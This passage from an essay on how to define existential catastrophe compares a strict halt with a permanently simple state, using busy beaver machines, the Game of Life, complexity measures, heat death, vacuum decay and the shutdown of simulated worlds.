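and the solution that applies is *p* ≈ 0.618. To halt, a counter that already stands very high would have to fall a very long way. Blanchard and colleagues give the chance as 0.618 to the power of 1,073,720,885, which is a decimal point followed by more than 224 million zeros. But the numbers are not coin tosses, and nobody has proved that Antihydra runs forever. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that bad models of this kind can predict certain halting for machines that provably never halt.

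Knowing a world's laws exactly doesn't necessarily let us predict how it will end. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system built on Google's Gemini that found compact rules like Antihydra's for eleven other six-state machines and proved them correct. Nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven halts. For another machine, BusyBeaverWiki gives an estimated 3/5 chance of a drifting repeat and a 2/5 chance of halting. If the estimate is right, that world will certainly end in one of these two ways, but nobody can say which.

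### A world without a halt instruction

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970, has no rule for halting. Its world is an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the rules. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. All cells update at once, and each round of updates is called a generation.

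In Conway's Game of Life, an empty board stays empty because a dead cell needs exactly three live neighbours to come alive. People say that such a pattern has died out, but the rules still apply to every cell. A block of four live cells in a square is just as permanent, since each of its cells has three live neighbours and survives, while no cell outside it has more than two. Under these rules, a pattern that has ended is the same as one that doesn't change, so the two definitions of catastrophe agree about the empty board. Only something outside the rules, such as a person switching off the computer, could produce a strict halt.

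Suitable patterns in Conway's Game of Life can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will die out. Conway thought that a large enough random board would probably produce "intelligent, self-reproducing animals" eventually.

The R-pentomino shows that even a tiny pattern can take a long time to settle. It has five live cells: a vertical line of three, with one more cell to the right of the top and one to the left of the middle. In the first generation the central cell dies of overcrowding and two new cells come alive, leaving six. The pattern then spreads and keeps changing until generation 1,103, when it settles into 116 live cells. They form eight blocks, seven other objects that never change, four "blinkers" that alternate between a horizontal and a vertical line of three, and six "gliders". A glider is a group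 of five cells that returns to its original shape every four generations, one square further along a diagonal.

This board never repeats exactly, even in a shifted position, because the gliders keep moving away while the other objects stay where they are. Yet anyone can work out its whole future. A million generations later, each glider will be 250,000 squares further along its diagonal and everything else will look the same. This is surely a simple future, so the definition needs a broader idea of simplicity than exact repetition.

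Calling the pattern settled also assumes that the rest of the board is empty and endless. If it weren't empty, something on its way from far off could disturb the pattern. If the board were finite and its opposite edges were joined, the gliders would come back and could crash into the debris, which might restart the activity. A finite board must eventually repeat, because it has a limited number of configurations, but even a ten-by-ten board has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰.

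### What waiting can show

Anyone outside the world can recognise a halt by waiting for it, but no general limit on how long to wait can be computed. Such a limit would have to be at least as large as BB(*n*) for every *n*. As Aaronson explains, computing it would solve the halting problem, because one could run each machine up to the limit and conclude that a machine still running would never halt. Mathematical proof is limited too, since a given system of axioms that proves only truths about whole numbers can settle only finitely many busy beaver numbers. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 372-state machine that never halts, although Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can't prove it.

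An observer can also recognise an exact repeat by waiting for it. If a deterministic world with no outside influence returns to an earlier configuration, it must repeat the same cycle forever, so a single return is proof. But the observer has to see the whole configuration. A person who lived through two identical days would have seen only part of the world, and a difference elsewhere could still change the third day.

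Establishing that some kind of event will never happen again is much harder. Aaronson proposed a variant of the busy beaver game that isolates this problem. One of the machine's states is a "beep state", and the machine beeps each time it enters that state. A machine *quasihalts* if it beeps only finitely often, and the game counts its steps up to the last beep (BusyBeaverWiki, *Beeping Busy Beaver*). The programmer Nick Drozd, who coined the word, explains it without beeps in *BBB(3, 3) > 10 ↑↑ 6* (2025). When a machine halts, it can never reach any of its states again, and when it quasihalts, this is true of only some of them.

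If a machine has been silent for a trillion steps, it may never beep again, or it may beep at the next step. Another beep would show only that this silence wasn't permanent, because the new beep could itself be the last. So waiting can't confirm whether a machine quasihalts. By contrast, if a machine halts, waiting long enough will confirm it. A machine could search for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and beep whenever it found a pair. It would quasihalt only if there were finitely many pairs, and no search, however long, could establish that.

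Even a way to solve the halting problem would not be enough to calculate the *beeping busy beaver* numbers, which give the latest step at which a machine with a given number of states can beep for the last time. For one to four states they are 1, 6, 55 and 32,779,478. The four-state record holder has no halt instruction. In a comment on Aaronson's *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, Drozd says that its tape is blank after 32,779,477 steps and that one step later it is stuck in a single state. According to its table, it then writes a 1 and moves left forever. Unlike an empty Life board, a blank tape does not end the activity, because the head still has instructions to follow.

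All the known record holders end in a drifting repeat, but quasihalting doesn't require one. Drozd mentions a three-state machine that quasihalts after 6 steps and blanks its tape after 34. A bigger machine could stop beeping and then keep doing new things forever.

Aaronson doesn't apply any of this to catastrophes, but unless the termination definition requires a strict halt, it has the same logical form as quasihalting, because both say that something will never happen again. If each beep stands for a moment when an observer exists, a universe that has been silent for a trillion years may have lost its observers for good or may be about to produce new ones. The simple-state definition has an advantage here only when the simple future is an exact repeat and someone has a complete view of it. A future that is simple in a looser sense raises the same difficulty, since something complex might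 still appear later.

### The length of each ending

Another way to compare the two endings is by the length of the programs that produce them. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, treats every computable universe as the output of a program, with commas between its successive states. Some universes are finite because their programs stop producing output, which is also the source of AIXI's missing probability. Another universe consists only of commas, an endless series of empty states, and Schmidhuber remarks that it is too simple for any learning to occur. It is easy to compare a universe that stops with one that goes blank at the same moment, though he doesn't do so.

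Two programs can force an ending at step *t* on a world whose rules would otherwise keep it going forever. One runs the rules for *t* steps and halts. The other runs them for *t* steps and then prints zeros forever. Both must contain the rules and the number *t*, so they differ only in a short final instruction. This difference means very little, because changing the programming language shifts program lengths by about as much. A prediction method that favours short programs, as AIXI's does, therefore gives almost no basis for expecting one ending more than the other.

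Often the ending follows from the rules, so the program doesn't need to include *t*. The two-state machine at the start of this section halts, moves back and forth or drifts depending on one entry in its table, and all three tables are the same size. Fifty-six bits are enough to specify any six-state table. One such table produces the current record holder's whole history, including when it halts, even though the number of steps is far too large to write out.

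The two lengths can be vastly different when a machine quasihalts. Let a machine print a 1 whenever it beeps and a 0 at every other step. After its last beep, at step *t*, it prints zeros forever, and its table fully describes that output. A program that prints the same history only up to the last beep has to stop at step *t*. BusyBeaverWiki notes that for large enough *n*, the beeping number for *n* states is greater than BB(BB(*n*)). A halting machine that runs that long needs more than BB(*n*) states. So a machine with *n* states can describe a world that falls silent, while the same world cut off at its last beep needs a machine with more than BB(*n*) states. Exact repeats don't create a gap like this, because a short additional program can compare configurations and stop when one comes back.

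This helps assess a claim in the forum post *Solomonoff's solipsism* that an ending "always makes the sequence more complex". The post uses Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction from short programs on which AIXI relies, to infer that some kind of afterlife is quite probable. The claim is right about many simple sequences. For example, "print 01 a million times" has to include a number that "print 01 forever" doesn't need. The claim is also right, to an extreme degree, about the machine that beeps for the last time.

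But stopping a sequence does not always make it more complex. If a sequence follows a law that takes a thousand bits to state, its first ten digits are much simpler than the whole. And in the two-state machine, an instruction to halt takes no more space than an instruction to continue.

The inference to an afterlife is weaker still. A program forced to switch to endless zeros at a particular step must specify that step, just as a program forced to stop there must. The extra length therefore favours the world continuing as before, but doesn't support any other kind of sequel. This extra length also comes from specifying the step, not from the ending itself. Any particular step is an unlikely place to stop, but there are very many steps, and their chances can add up to a substantial probability of stopping.

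A reply under the post raises a different objection, that the sequence an observer receives is only a small part of the world that produces it. Very simple laws could describe a universe that lasts forever, yet those laws and the position of the camera supplying the sequence could together imply that the camera is about to fail and the sequence will soon end. Whether the sequence ends is therefore a separate question from what the laws of physics predict for the universe after its stars have burned out.

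## Heat death and vacuum decay

The physical universe may end up much like the computer that prints zeros. In *heat death*, it runs out of free energy, the kind that can do work, and its matter approaches *equilibrium*, a condition in which nothing changes on a large scale. A steam engine works because its boiler is hotter than the air around it. If both were at the same temperature, the energy would still be there, but the engine couldn't use it. After heat death, this would be true everywhere. Particles would keep moving under the laws of physics, so heat death is not a strict halt.

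Heat death is also a long way off. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, estimated the timeline of a universe that expands forever. The last stars would cool after about 10¹⁴ years, some 7,000 times the universe's present age. By 10¹⁹ years, stars would have drifted out of their galaxies. A black hole as heavy as the sun would evaporate in about 10⁶⁴ years, and if protons never decay, the remaining solid matter would turn into iron after 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, put heat death about 10¹⁰⁰ years from now, after the black holes have evaporated and the accelerating expansion of space has dispersed the particles.

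### A short description of a disordered world

Whether heat death is a simple state depends on how detailed the description must be. A cup of coffee with cream can be modeled as a grid of 100 by 100 cells, half of them cream. Before stirring, "cream on top, coffee below" describes every cell. After mixing, "evenly mixed" describes how the cup looks but not which cells contain cream. There are about 2⁹⁹⁹³ ways to place the cream, and nearly all of them look evenly mixed, so a full description of one of them usually takes about 9,993 bits.

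Physicists call the large-scale description the *macrostate* and the exact arrangement the *microstate*. The *entropy* of a macrostate is the logarithm of the number of microstates that fit it. Heat death is a macrostate of very high entropy. Its large-scale description is short, but a typical microstate has close to the maximum Kolmogorov complexity.

Whether a typical microstate has high Kolmogorov complexity depends on where its details came from. If the universe began in a simple state and follows deterministic laws, then the laws, the starting state and the elapsed time together describe any later microstate, however messy it looks. Even in the smallest units of time that physicists use, 10¹⁰⁰ years is a number of only about 500 binary digits. The complexity would then stay low, as it does for the tape of a small Turing machine. It would be high if the details came from chance, either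 at the start or along the way. Neither result helps much in defining a catastrophe, because today's universe also counts as simple in the first case, and the dead universe counts as more complex than the living one in the second.

### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues used a measure that is low for both order and noise. They blur the picture first and then ask how long a description the blurred picture needs, which they call its *apparent complexity*. Their test was a simulated cup of coffee, the "coffee automaton". It starts with cream in the top half of a grid and coffee in the bottom half, and it comes in two versions:

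- In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle. At each step the program picks a neighbouring pair of cream and coffee at random and swaps them.
- In the non-interacting version, each cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at every step, and any number of them can share a cell.

The program blurs the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the square of cells around it, then sorts the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed. It compresses the result with an ordinary compression program and uses the file size as the measure of complexity. It estimates entropy from the compressed file size of the unblurred grid.

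In both versions the entropy rose and stayed high, while the complexity rose and then fell. The peak complexity was proportional to the width of the grid, and the time to reach it was proportional to the number of cells.

Part of this result was an artifact. When a blurred region lies on the border between two categories, tiny random differences put some of its cells in one and some in the other, which makes the file longer even though the region contains nothing interesting. Aaronson and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with seven categories and moved a cell by one category if that made it match most of its row. The hump remained in the interacting version, but the curve for the non-interacting version flattened to a low value.

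They proved that the complexity of the blurred picture should be low when the particles move independently. The expected amount of cream in a block of cells then depends only on the block's row, the size of the grid and the time. If the blocks are large enough, the actual amounts almost always stay close to the expected ones. Describing the blurred picture for a grid *n* cells wide after *t* steps therefore takes at most about log₂ *n* + log₂ *t* bits, plus a constant. With *n* = 100 and *t* = 1,000,000, that is about 27 bits plus the constant. So mixing alone doesn't produce complexity, even in a system that goes from order to disorder.

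Aaronson and colleagues had only simulations for the interacting version, and they left a proof as an open problem. Compressed file sizes can't settle the question, because a better compression program might find a shorter description. They also admit that the choice of blur rests on human ideas of what is interesting. They argue that averaging over neighbouring cells is natural because physical influences act locally and large features are easier to observe than small ones.

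They expect the universe to follow the same curve, from a smooth hot plasma through galaxies and planets to heat death. Measured by apparent complexity, heat death fits the simple-state definition about as well as anything in physics can. But this measure ignores anything smaller than the blur, so a universe would still look dead if a civilisation survived in machines too small and too evenly spread to affect the averages.

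### Two measures that do not need a blur

*Logical depth* measures how long the shortest program for an object takes to run. The computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced the concept and explains it in his slides *Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (2016). A long row of 1s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. The record of a series of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program just prints the digits. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to finish, so it probably has a long history.

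In a deterministic toy world that starts in a simple state, depth at first grows with time, because the best way to describe the present state is to rerun its history. But rerunning the history requires knowing the exact number of steps, and after an enormously long time that number takes as many digits to write as the state itself. A program that just prints the state is then equally short and much faster, so the state has become shallow.

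But this happens much later than equilibrium. A deterministic world with 10,000 two-valued cells would have to run for around 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps before the step number took as many bits to write down as the state. By this measure, a universe with deterministic laws and a simple start could remain deep for an extremely long time after it had gone cold and uniform, because its particles would still encode a history that nobody could read. Aaronson and colleagues also object to depth because they know of no efficient way to estimate it, and because a short, fast program can produce very intricate patterns, as the Game of Life does.

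They also considered *sophistication*, which splits the description of an object into a patterned part and a random part and counts only the length of the patterned part. It doesn't require choosing a blur, but they show that it almost never becomes large in a system like the coffee cup, because the phrase "a typical result of running this short program for *t* steps" captures all the pattern in the cup, even when it is full of swirls. If our universe is also a typical result of short laws plus chance, it isn't sophisticated and never will be, so a simple-state definition based on sophistication would already apply today.

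### Does a warm gas compute?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has proposed a principle that would make heat death look much less final. His *principle of computational equivalence*, as stated in the Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, is that all systems above a low threshold are equivalent in the sophistication of their computations. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram writes that turbulence in the gas around a star should rather quickly do more computation than the whole of human intellectual history. If intelligence is just the ability to perform sophisticated computations, he concludes in *Intelligence in the Universe*, we should see it "all over the place".

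Wolfram's argument can be turned into an objection to the termination definition, though he is not discussing existential catastrophe. A gas at equilibrium still has particles colliding according to definite rules. If those collisions are as sophisticated a computation as the activity of a brain, then complex computation continues after heat death, and the termination definition doesn't count heat death as an existential catastrophe.

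The simplest reply is that turbulence needs a supply of free energy, which heat death removes. This answers Wolfram's example but not the objection, because microscopic collisions continue at any temperature above absolute zero.

One could also reply that these collisions are noise, and that noise doesn't count as complex computation. Wolfram would answer that a gas looks random only to observers with limited computing power, who can't work out the simple rules behind its motion. A more capable observer might not call it noise. This is a fair point, and a problem for any definition meant to apply after all observers are gone. The practical remedy is to set a standard beforehand, such as whether present-day methods could distinguish the motion from coin tosses.

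Bennett has a better reply. He considers using the ability to carry out any computation as the test for an observer, but finds it "too easy" because even a computer fed random programs passes. He suggests looking instead for a structure that contains a map or explanation of its surroundings and shows evidence of improving it. Such a map requires correlations between distant things. For example, coins from Grenada and Canada can bear the same queen's head because the two countries share some history. At equilibrium, in Bennett's account, only correlations over short distances remain, so a gas might pass through many elaborate configurations without any of them representing its surroundings.

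Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "complex computation" means. Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, dismisses the principle as empty. That seems too harsh, but we can't use a principle that puts a brain and a cloud of gas in the same class to work out what would be lost if only the gas remained. Wolfram also concedes that full evidence that human thinking obeys the principle will come only gradually, as computers reproduce more of human thinking.

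### Thinking forever on finite energy

Dyson concluded that thinking beings could go on thinking as the universe cooled. His argument assumes that a mind depends on the structure of its parts and not on their material, so life could move from flesh and blood into something better suited to the cold. It also relies on a *scaling hypothesis*, which implies that if we copied a creature with all its energies halved and put the copy in surroundings at half the temperature, it would have the same experiences at half the speed.

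If a creature's rate of experience is proportional to its temperature, the energy it uses per second is proportional to the square of its temperature, because in the cold it lives more slowly and needs less energy to get rid of the same amount of entropy. The energy it uses per moment of experience is therefore proportional to temperature. If it could keep cooling so that each thought took half as much energy as the one before, an endless series of thoughts would take only twice as much energy as the first, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

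The obstacle is waste heat. The heat a creature produces falls as the square of its temperature, but the power it can radiate away falls at least as fast as the cube. Below a certain temperature, a creature that is always awake would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson's solution is hibernation, in which the creature wakes for a shrinking fraction of the time and keeps radiating while it sleeps.

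In his example, both the temperature and the waking fraction fall as *t*⁻³ᐟ⁸, where *t* is the age of the universe. The two totals then behave very differently:

- Experience builds up at a rate proportional to waking fraction times temperature, or *t*⁻³ᐟ⁴. Its total grows as *t*¹ᐟ⁴, which has no limit.
- Energy use is proportional to waking fraction times temperature squared, or *t*⁻⁹ᐟ⁸. Its total over all future time is finite.

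By the time the universe is 256 times its present age, the creature will have used half its energy, and its total subjective time will have quadrupled. With every further 256-fold increase in the universe's age, the creature uses half its remaining energy and its total subjective time quadruples again. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could survive forever on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

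Dyson also wanted immortal beings to have a growing memory, because he thought it hardly worthwhile to live forever if one must eventually erase every trace of one's origins. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms has a fixed capacity. The angle between two stars could store more digits as space expands, provided someone could measure it precisely enough, but this capacity would grow only with the logarithm of time.

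Two decades later, evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating undermined the scheme. If the acceleration is caused by a cosmological constant, which is a constant energy density in empty space, it comes with a faint background radiation whose temperature never falls. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no creature can stay colder than this radiation without a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each moment of experience therefore requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy can support only a finite number of moments.

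They argue that Dyson's plan fails in other expanding universes too. A civilisation can gather only finite energy, even if the universe contains an infinite amount. A hibernating society also needs an alarm clock, which uses power and eventually breaks. If it breaks when nobody is awake to repair it, the society never wakes up.

The last hope Krauss and Starkman examine is computation that uses almost no energy, which is possible in principle if a computer runs slowly enough and never erases anything. But a civilisation with finite memory can't take in anything new without erasing something old, and erasing produces heat. If it erases nothing, it can only pass through the states it already has, which they call "eternal reshuffling of the same data". They allow that this might be a kind of nirvana but decline to call it life.

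If the reshuffling supports experience, that existence would meet the simple-state definition but not the termination definition. Observers would never disappear, but the world would only repeat old states. The assumption that observers need complexity doesn't help much here, because each state could be as complex as a human brain even though the succession of states is repetitive.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) accepts that Dyson's original scheme fails if the acceleration continues, but reports that Dyson could keep its core by replacing digital computers with analog ones, whose quantities vary continuously. It is hard to see how this would help, because background radiation at a fixed temperature would presumably blur the finest differences between those quantities. But the acceleration might not last. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) explains that the outcome depends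 on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, and that physicists have many incompatible models of it, most of which imply that life eventually dies out.

### Observers by accident

Even if every civilisation dies out, chance may produce new observers. An isolated system with finitely many states and reversible laws must eventually return to its starting state, which is called a *Poincaré recurrence*. One toy gas from the Wolfram Institute repeats after 7,022 steps, but the time needed generally grows exponentially with the size of the system. In the interacting coffee automaton on a 100 by 100 grid, all the cream would return to the top after more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps on average. A system that can spread out forever needn't return.

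Smaller fluctuations are much less rare than a full recurrence. A *Boltzmann brain*, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is a chance fluctuation just large enough to make a working brain for a moment, with memories of a life that never happened. According to Bennett, current models predict that the far future is an equilibrium at a temperature above zero that lasts forever. That allows for infinitely many such brains. If they exist, almost all observers with experiences like ours might be fluctuations. Some cosmologists find this conclusion so unwelcome that they have suggested the universe must end first.

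Other cosmologists doubt that Boltzmann brains would ever form. Bennett describes a 2014 argument by Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack that the late universe contains none because nothing in it would make a permanent record of them. He finds this unreasonable because all experience may be impermanent, and because whether something is an observer should depend on its own workings, not on what an outside measurement would show.

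He supports this with a thought experiment by the physicist Jess Riedel, in which someone very powerful tosses a heavily biased coin and, depending on the result, prepares a region of space with or without a copy of the solar system. With the right odds, no measurement on the region can distinguish this mixture from an ordinary equilibrium state. It is then hard to explain why the inhabitants would have some chance of existing in the mixture but none in the equilibrium state. Pollack replied that the 2014 argument covers only equilibrium states linked to the rest of the universe in one particular way. The dispute is about quantum mechanics, and neither definition of catastrophe can settle it.

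If Boltzmann brains form, heat death does not meet the termination definition, because there will always be more observers. Strictly, it does not meet the simple-state definition either, because a brain is not a simple state, so the universe has not entered a set of simple states that it can never leave. But the simple-state definition is easier to repair. Heat death meets it if we require only that almost all later states be simple. Requiring almost no later observers is less natural, because infinitely many brains might form over infinite time, however rare they are. It would be better to require that no observers last long enough to learn anything, since a few seconds of confused experience every so often hardly make up for a lost civilisation.

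### Too late to be a catastrophe

Heat death doesn't usually count as an existential catastrophe because of the word "premature" in Bostrom's definition. But an ending can be premature even if it is unavoidable. If something unstoppable destroyed humanity next year, it would still be a terrible loss, because physics would otherwise have allowed a much longer future. Once the universe's free energy runs out, there is no such future to lose. Krauss and Starkman put the physical limits on civilisation at more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years, and remark that their conclusion may be of more philosophical than practical interest.

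How premature an ending is therefore depends on how long the future could have been. If Krauss and Starkman are right, a civilisation that lasts until its energy runs out has lost nothing. If Dyson was right, the same civilisation could have lasted forever with a better plan, so any ending is premature. Two people could agree on every event in a world's history and still disagree about whether it contained a catastrophe, because they disagree about what else was physically possible.

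A civilisation can also bring about an early heat death in the part of the universe it can reach. Krauss and Starkman describe a choice between living briefly "in high-powered luxury" and becoming gradually simpler until consciousness is lost. A civilisation that used up its energy in a million years would leave the same cold equilibrium as one that made it last for 10⁵⁰ years, so both definitions treat the two cases alike. Most people would call only the first a catastrophe. To match that judgment, a definition has to compare when the end comes with how late it could have come.

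### A new vacuum

*Vacuum decay* could happen at any time, without warning. In modern physics, empty space is a state of the quantum fields that fill it, and this state persists because any small change to the fields requires energy. But a larger change might lead to a different state with less energy. If such a state exists, ours is a *false vacuum*, which physicists also call metastable.

A false vacuum can decay when a tiny bubble of the lower-energy state appears somewhere by quantum tunnelling, a process that carries a system through a barrier it hasn't enough energy to climb. For a bubble of radius *r*, the conversion releases energy in proportion to the volume, while the wall costs energy in proportion to the surface area. The total is

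*E* = 4π*r*²*S* − (4/3)π*r*³*ε*,

where *S* is the energy of each unit of wall and *ε* is the energy released per unit of volume. At *r* = 3*S*/*ε* the two terms cancel. Energy conservation allows a bubble of that size to appear out of nothing, and it then grows at close to the speed of light, converting everything it meets.

Inside a bubble of new vacuum, the forces and particles would be different, so no present form of life or chemistry could survive. Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, asked how gravity affects the interior. They assumed a thin bubble wall and a present vacuum with zero energy, so the new vacuum has negative energy. Space inside such a bubble expands at first, then collapses within "microseconds or less". Before this calculation, they wrote, one could hope that the new vacuum might in time support "at least some structures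 capable of knowing joy", but the collapse leaves no time for that.

Coleman and De Luccia's result depends on the energy of the new vacuum. Our vacuum has since turned out to have a small positive energy, so a small enough drop would leave the bubble's interior at zero or above. For a drop to exactly zero, they found ordinary flat space inside the bubble and no collapse. They mention that we may be living in the debris of an earlier decay, in which case stars, planets and intelligent life formed after at least one vacuum decay.

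In the collapsing case, vacuum decay is the nearest thing in known physics to a strict halt. The termination definition applies inside the bubble, but no lasting state exists there to which the simple-state definition could apply. In an accelerating universe, space expands too fast for a bubble to reach places beyond a certain distance, which Krauss and Starkman put at about 18 billion light years. Vacuum decay could therefore destroy everything that humanity might ever reach without ending all observers.

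Nobody knows whether our vacuum is false. The answer depends mainly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) gives 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV as the highest mass at which the vacuum is fully stable, assuming the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, holds at extremely high energies. (Physicists measure particle masses in GeV.) *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) quotes a measured mass of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which slightly favours a false vacuum but doesn't rule out a stable one. If the vacuum is false, its expected lifetime is much longer than the present age of the universe.

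An exact lifetime is hard to give because the probability of decay depends exponentially on how strongly the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, acts on itself at high energies. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (2025) multiplies a very large number, representing the space and time available for a decay, by exp(−1/(6*a*)), where *a* measures the strength of this self-interaction. If *a* is 0.0001, the exponential is about 10⁻⁷²⁴. Doubling *a* raises it to about 10⁻³⁶². The crudest version of the calculation implies that the vacuum should have decayed long ago, and only the more precise versions are consistent with its survival.

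In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 20 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The answers averaged 45.6% but fell into three groups. Seven physicists gave 70% or more, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10% or less, many because they don't trust the model at the energies involved. The other six chose 50%, often to say that they had no idea.

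The survey also asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could set off a decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered 0%. Some reasoned that the hot early universe would already have triggered one, while others thought the energy required was out of reach. Five answered 90% or more, because they thought a determined civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics permit. Stone and colleagues stress that none of this bears on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities. But if the five are right, a distant civilisation could accidentally trigger a decay that would otherwise not happen until the universe was far older than it is now.

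Our vacuum's survival for 13.8 billion years is weaker evidence of its stability than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had decayed. AIXI becomes overconfident for the same reason. Bennett cites an argument by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom that avoids this problem. Planets that could support life were forming for several billion years before Earth formed. If decays were frequent, most observers would live on those early planets, and we would probably not find ourselves on one that formed so late.

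## The shutdown of a simulated world

Switching off a computer that runs a whole world is the clearest case of a strict halt, because nothing comes after that world's last state. Vacuum decay only comes close to a strict halt. A shutdown threatens us if we live in a simulated world.

Nick Bostrom's *simulation argument* is a reason to take that possibility seriously. An advanced civilisation could have enough computing power to simulate the lives of its ancestors many times over. If many civilisations did this and the simulated people were conscious, nearly everyone with experiences like ours would be simulated. So at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none that survive want to run them, or we are probably in a simulation. The argument assumes that a computer can support a mind, and that people who can't tell whether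 they are simulated should judge how likely it is by the share of people like them who are. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, estimates a probability of about 60% that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress doesn't halt in the next century.

Bostrom listed shutdown as an existential risk in his 2002 paper. He ranked it third, in rough order of probability, among the disasters that could suddenly wipe out intelligent life on Earth, behind nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. He thought that until someone refuted the simulation argument, it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave shutdown out.

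### Why someone might stop the program

Greene (2018) argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that we could provoke a shutdown by building simulations of our own. Every computation in a simulated world runs on the simulators' hardware. If simulated people simulate their ancestors, and those ancestors do the same, the demand for computing power grows without limit. Programmers today usually terminate programs that behave like this.

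The simulators could instead change the simulated world so that its computers didn't work or its people didn't want to simulate anyone. But that would spoil the simulation for research. Someone who wants to know what caused the First World War needs simulated people who think as real people did, in a world with the same laws. The researcher also needs a vast number of runs with slightly different starting conditions, so losing one would presumably matter little.

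Greene explores the decision with an imaginary computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will simulate her past life millions of times. To prevent nesting, it terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. Margaret can't tell whether she is the original. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that she is simulated, given that she runs the program, the expected value of running it is

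(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below 1/2.

But the simulated Margarets have the same reasons for and against running the program as the original. If Margaret decides to run it, the original probably did too, so there are millions of simulated Margarets and only one original. Even with one million, *p* is about 0.999999 and the expected value is almost −1. If she refrains for reasons that the original would share, the original never ran the program, so she is probably the original.

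This calculation uses *evidential decision theory*, which counts Margaret's choice as evidence about her situation. Under *causal decision theory*, only the effects of her choice matter, and the recommended choice keeps changing as she deliberates, because her confidence that running the program would kill her should rise and fall with her confidence that she will run it. Greene still thinks that running it is intuitively irrational.

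A real civilisation would lose far more from the end of its world than it would gain from running ancestor simulations. If the loss were a thousand times the gain, running them would be a bad bet once *p* exceeded about one in a thousand. Greene provisionally concludes that we should refrain from creating ancestor simulations and that we should believe we are not in one. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, point out that this reasoning works best if our simulators are our descendants. If they are aliens, our restraint is much weaker evidence of what they would do.

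Greene also worries about experiments that look for signs of a simulation. In 2012 physicists proposed searching for such signs in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares this to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. Finding no signs would prove little, because a good simulation could hide them, while a discovery could change the course of history so much that the simulation became useless to the simulators, who might then stop it.

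Put into symbols, which he doesn't use here, let *s* be the chance that the experiment finds something, *k* the value of the knowledge, *q* the chance that the discovery leads to a shutdown and *d* the loss if it does. If finding nothing is worth nothing, the expected value is

*s* × (*k* − *q* × *d*).

The experiment will probably find nothing, but that doesn't help justify it, because a small *s* shrinks the benefit and the danger equally. If the end of the world is a million times as bad as the knowledge is good, the experiment is worthwhile only if *q* is below one in a million. Nobody has any real evidence about *q*. Greene allows that some simulations might exist to study how people react to such a discovery, and Turchin and colleagues note that simulators could rewind the program and correct the fault. Neither possibility makes *q* tiny, but Greene argues for a *q* well above one in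 a million only by extrapolating from present-day programming habits.

### How long simulations might last

Turchin and colleagues classify simulations by purpose, size and creator, among other things. The purposes include research, entertainment and bringing back the dead from records of their lives. A simulation could cover a whole universe or one person's experiences, and last for trillions of years or a fraction of a second. Simulating every atom in the observable universe at normal speed might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ for one human mind. Turchin and colleagues expect most simulations to be small and short, because a fixed amount of computing power can run far more of these than large, long ones.

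Their leading candidates for our own world include a research simulation of the period in which a civilisation first builds superintelligent AI. Aliens might run many of these simulations to find out how often civilisations survive this period. Each might cover about 150 years, from the start of the twentieth century. The paper concludes that our world, if it is of this kind, will end within tens to hundreds of years. Simulations that bring back the dead are an exception, because their inhabitants would move on to an afterlife.

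The estimate is fragile because it treats us as living in a randomly chosen simulation, when it seems more natural to treat us as randomly chosen inhabitants. One simulation of ten billion people has as many inhabitants as ten billion simulations of one person each, so large and long simulations should count for much more than Turchin and colleagues allow. The figure of 150 years also depends on a guess about what would interest beings we know nothing about.

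Even a modest risk of shutdown would change how much the distant future matters. If the chance of shutdown were 1% per century, the world would last another 10,000 years on average. Saad argues that this risk weakens the case for trying to improve the distant future, whether or not anyone can reduce the risk.

### Stopped, empty or dull

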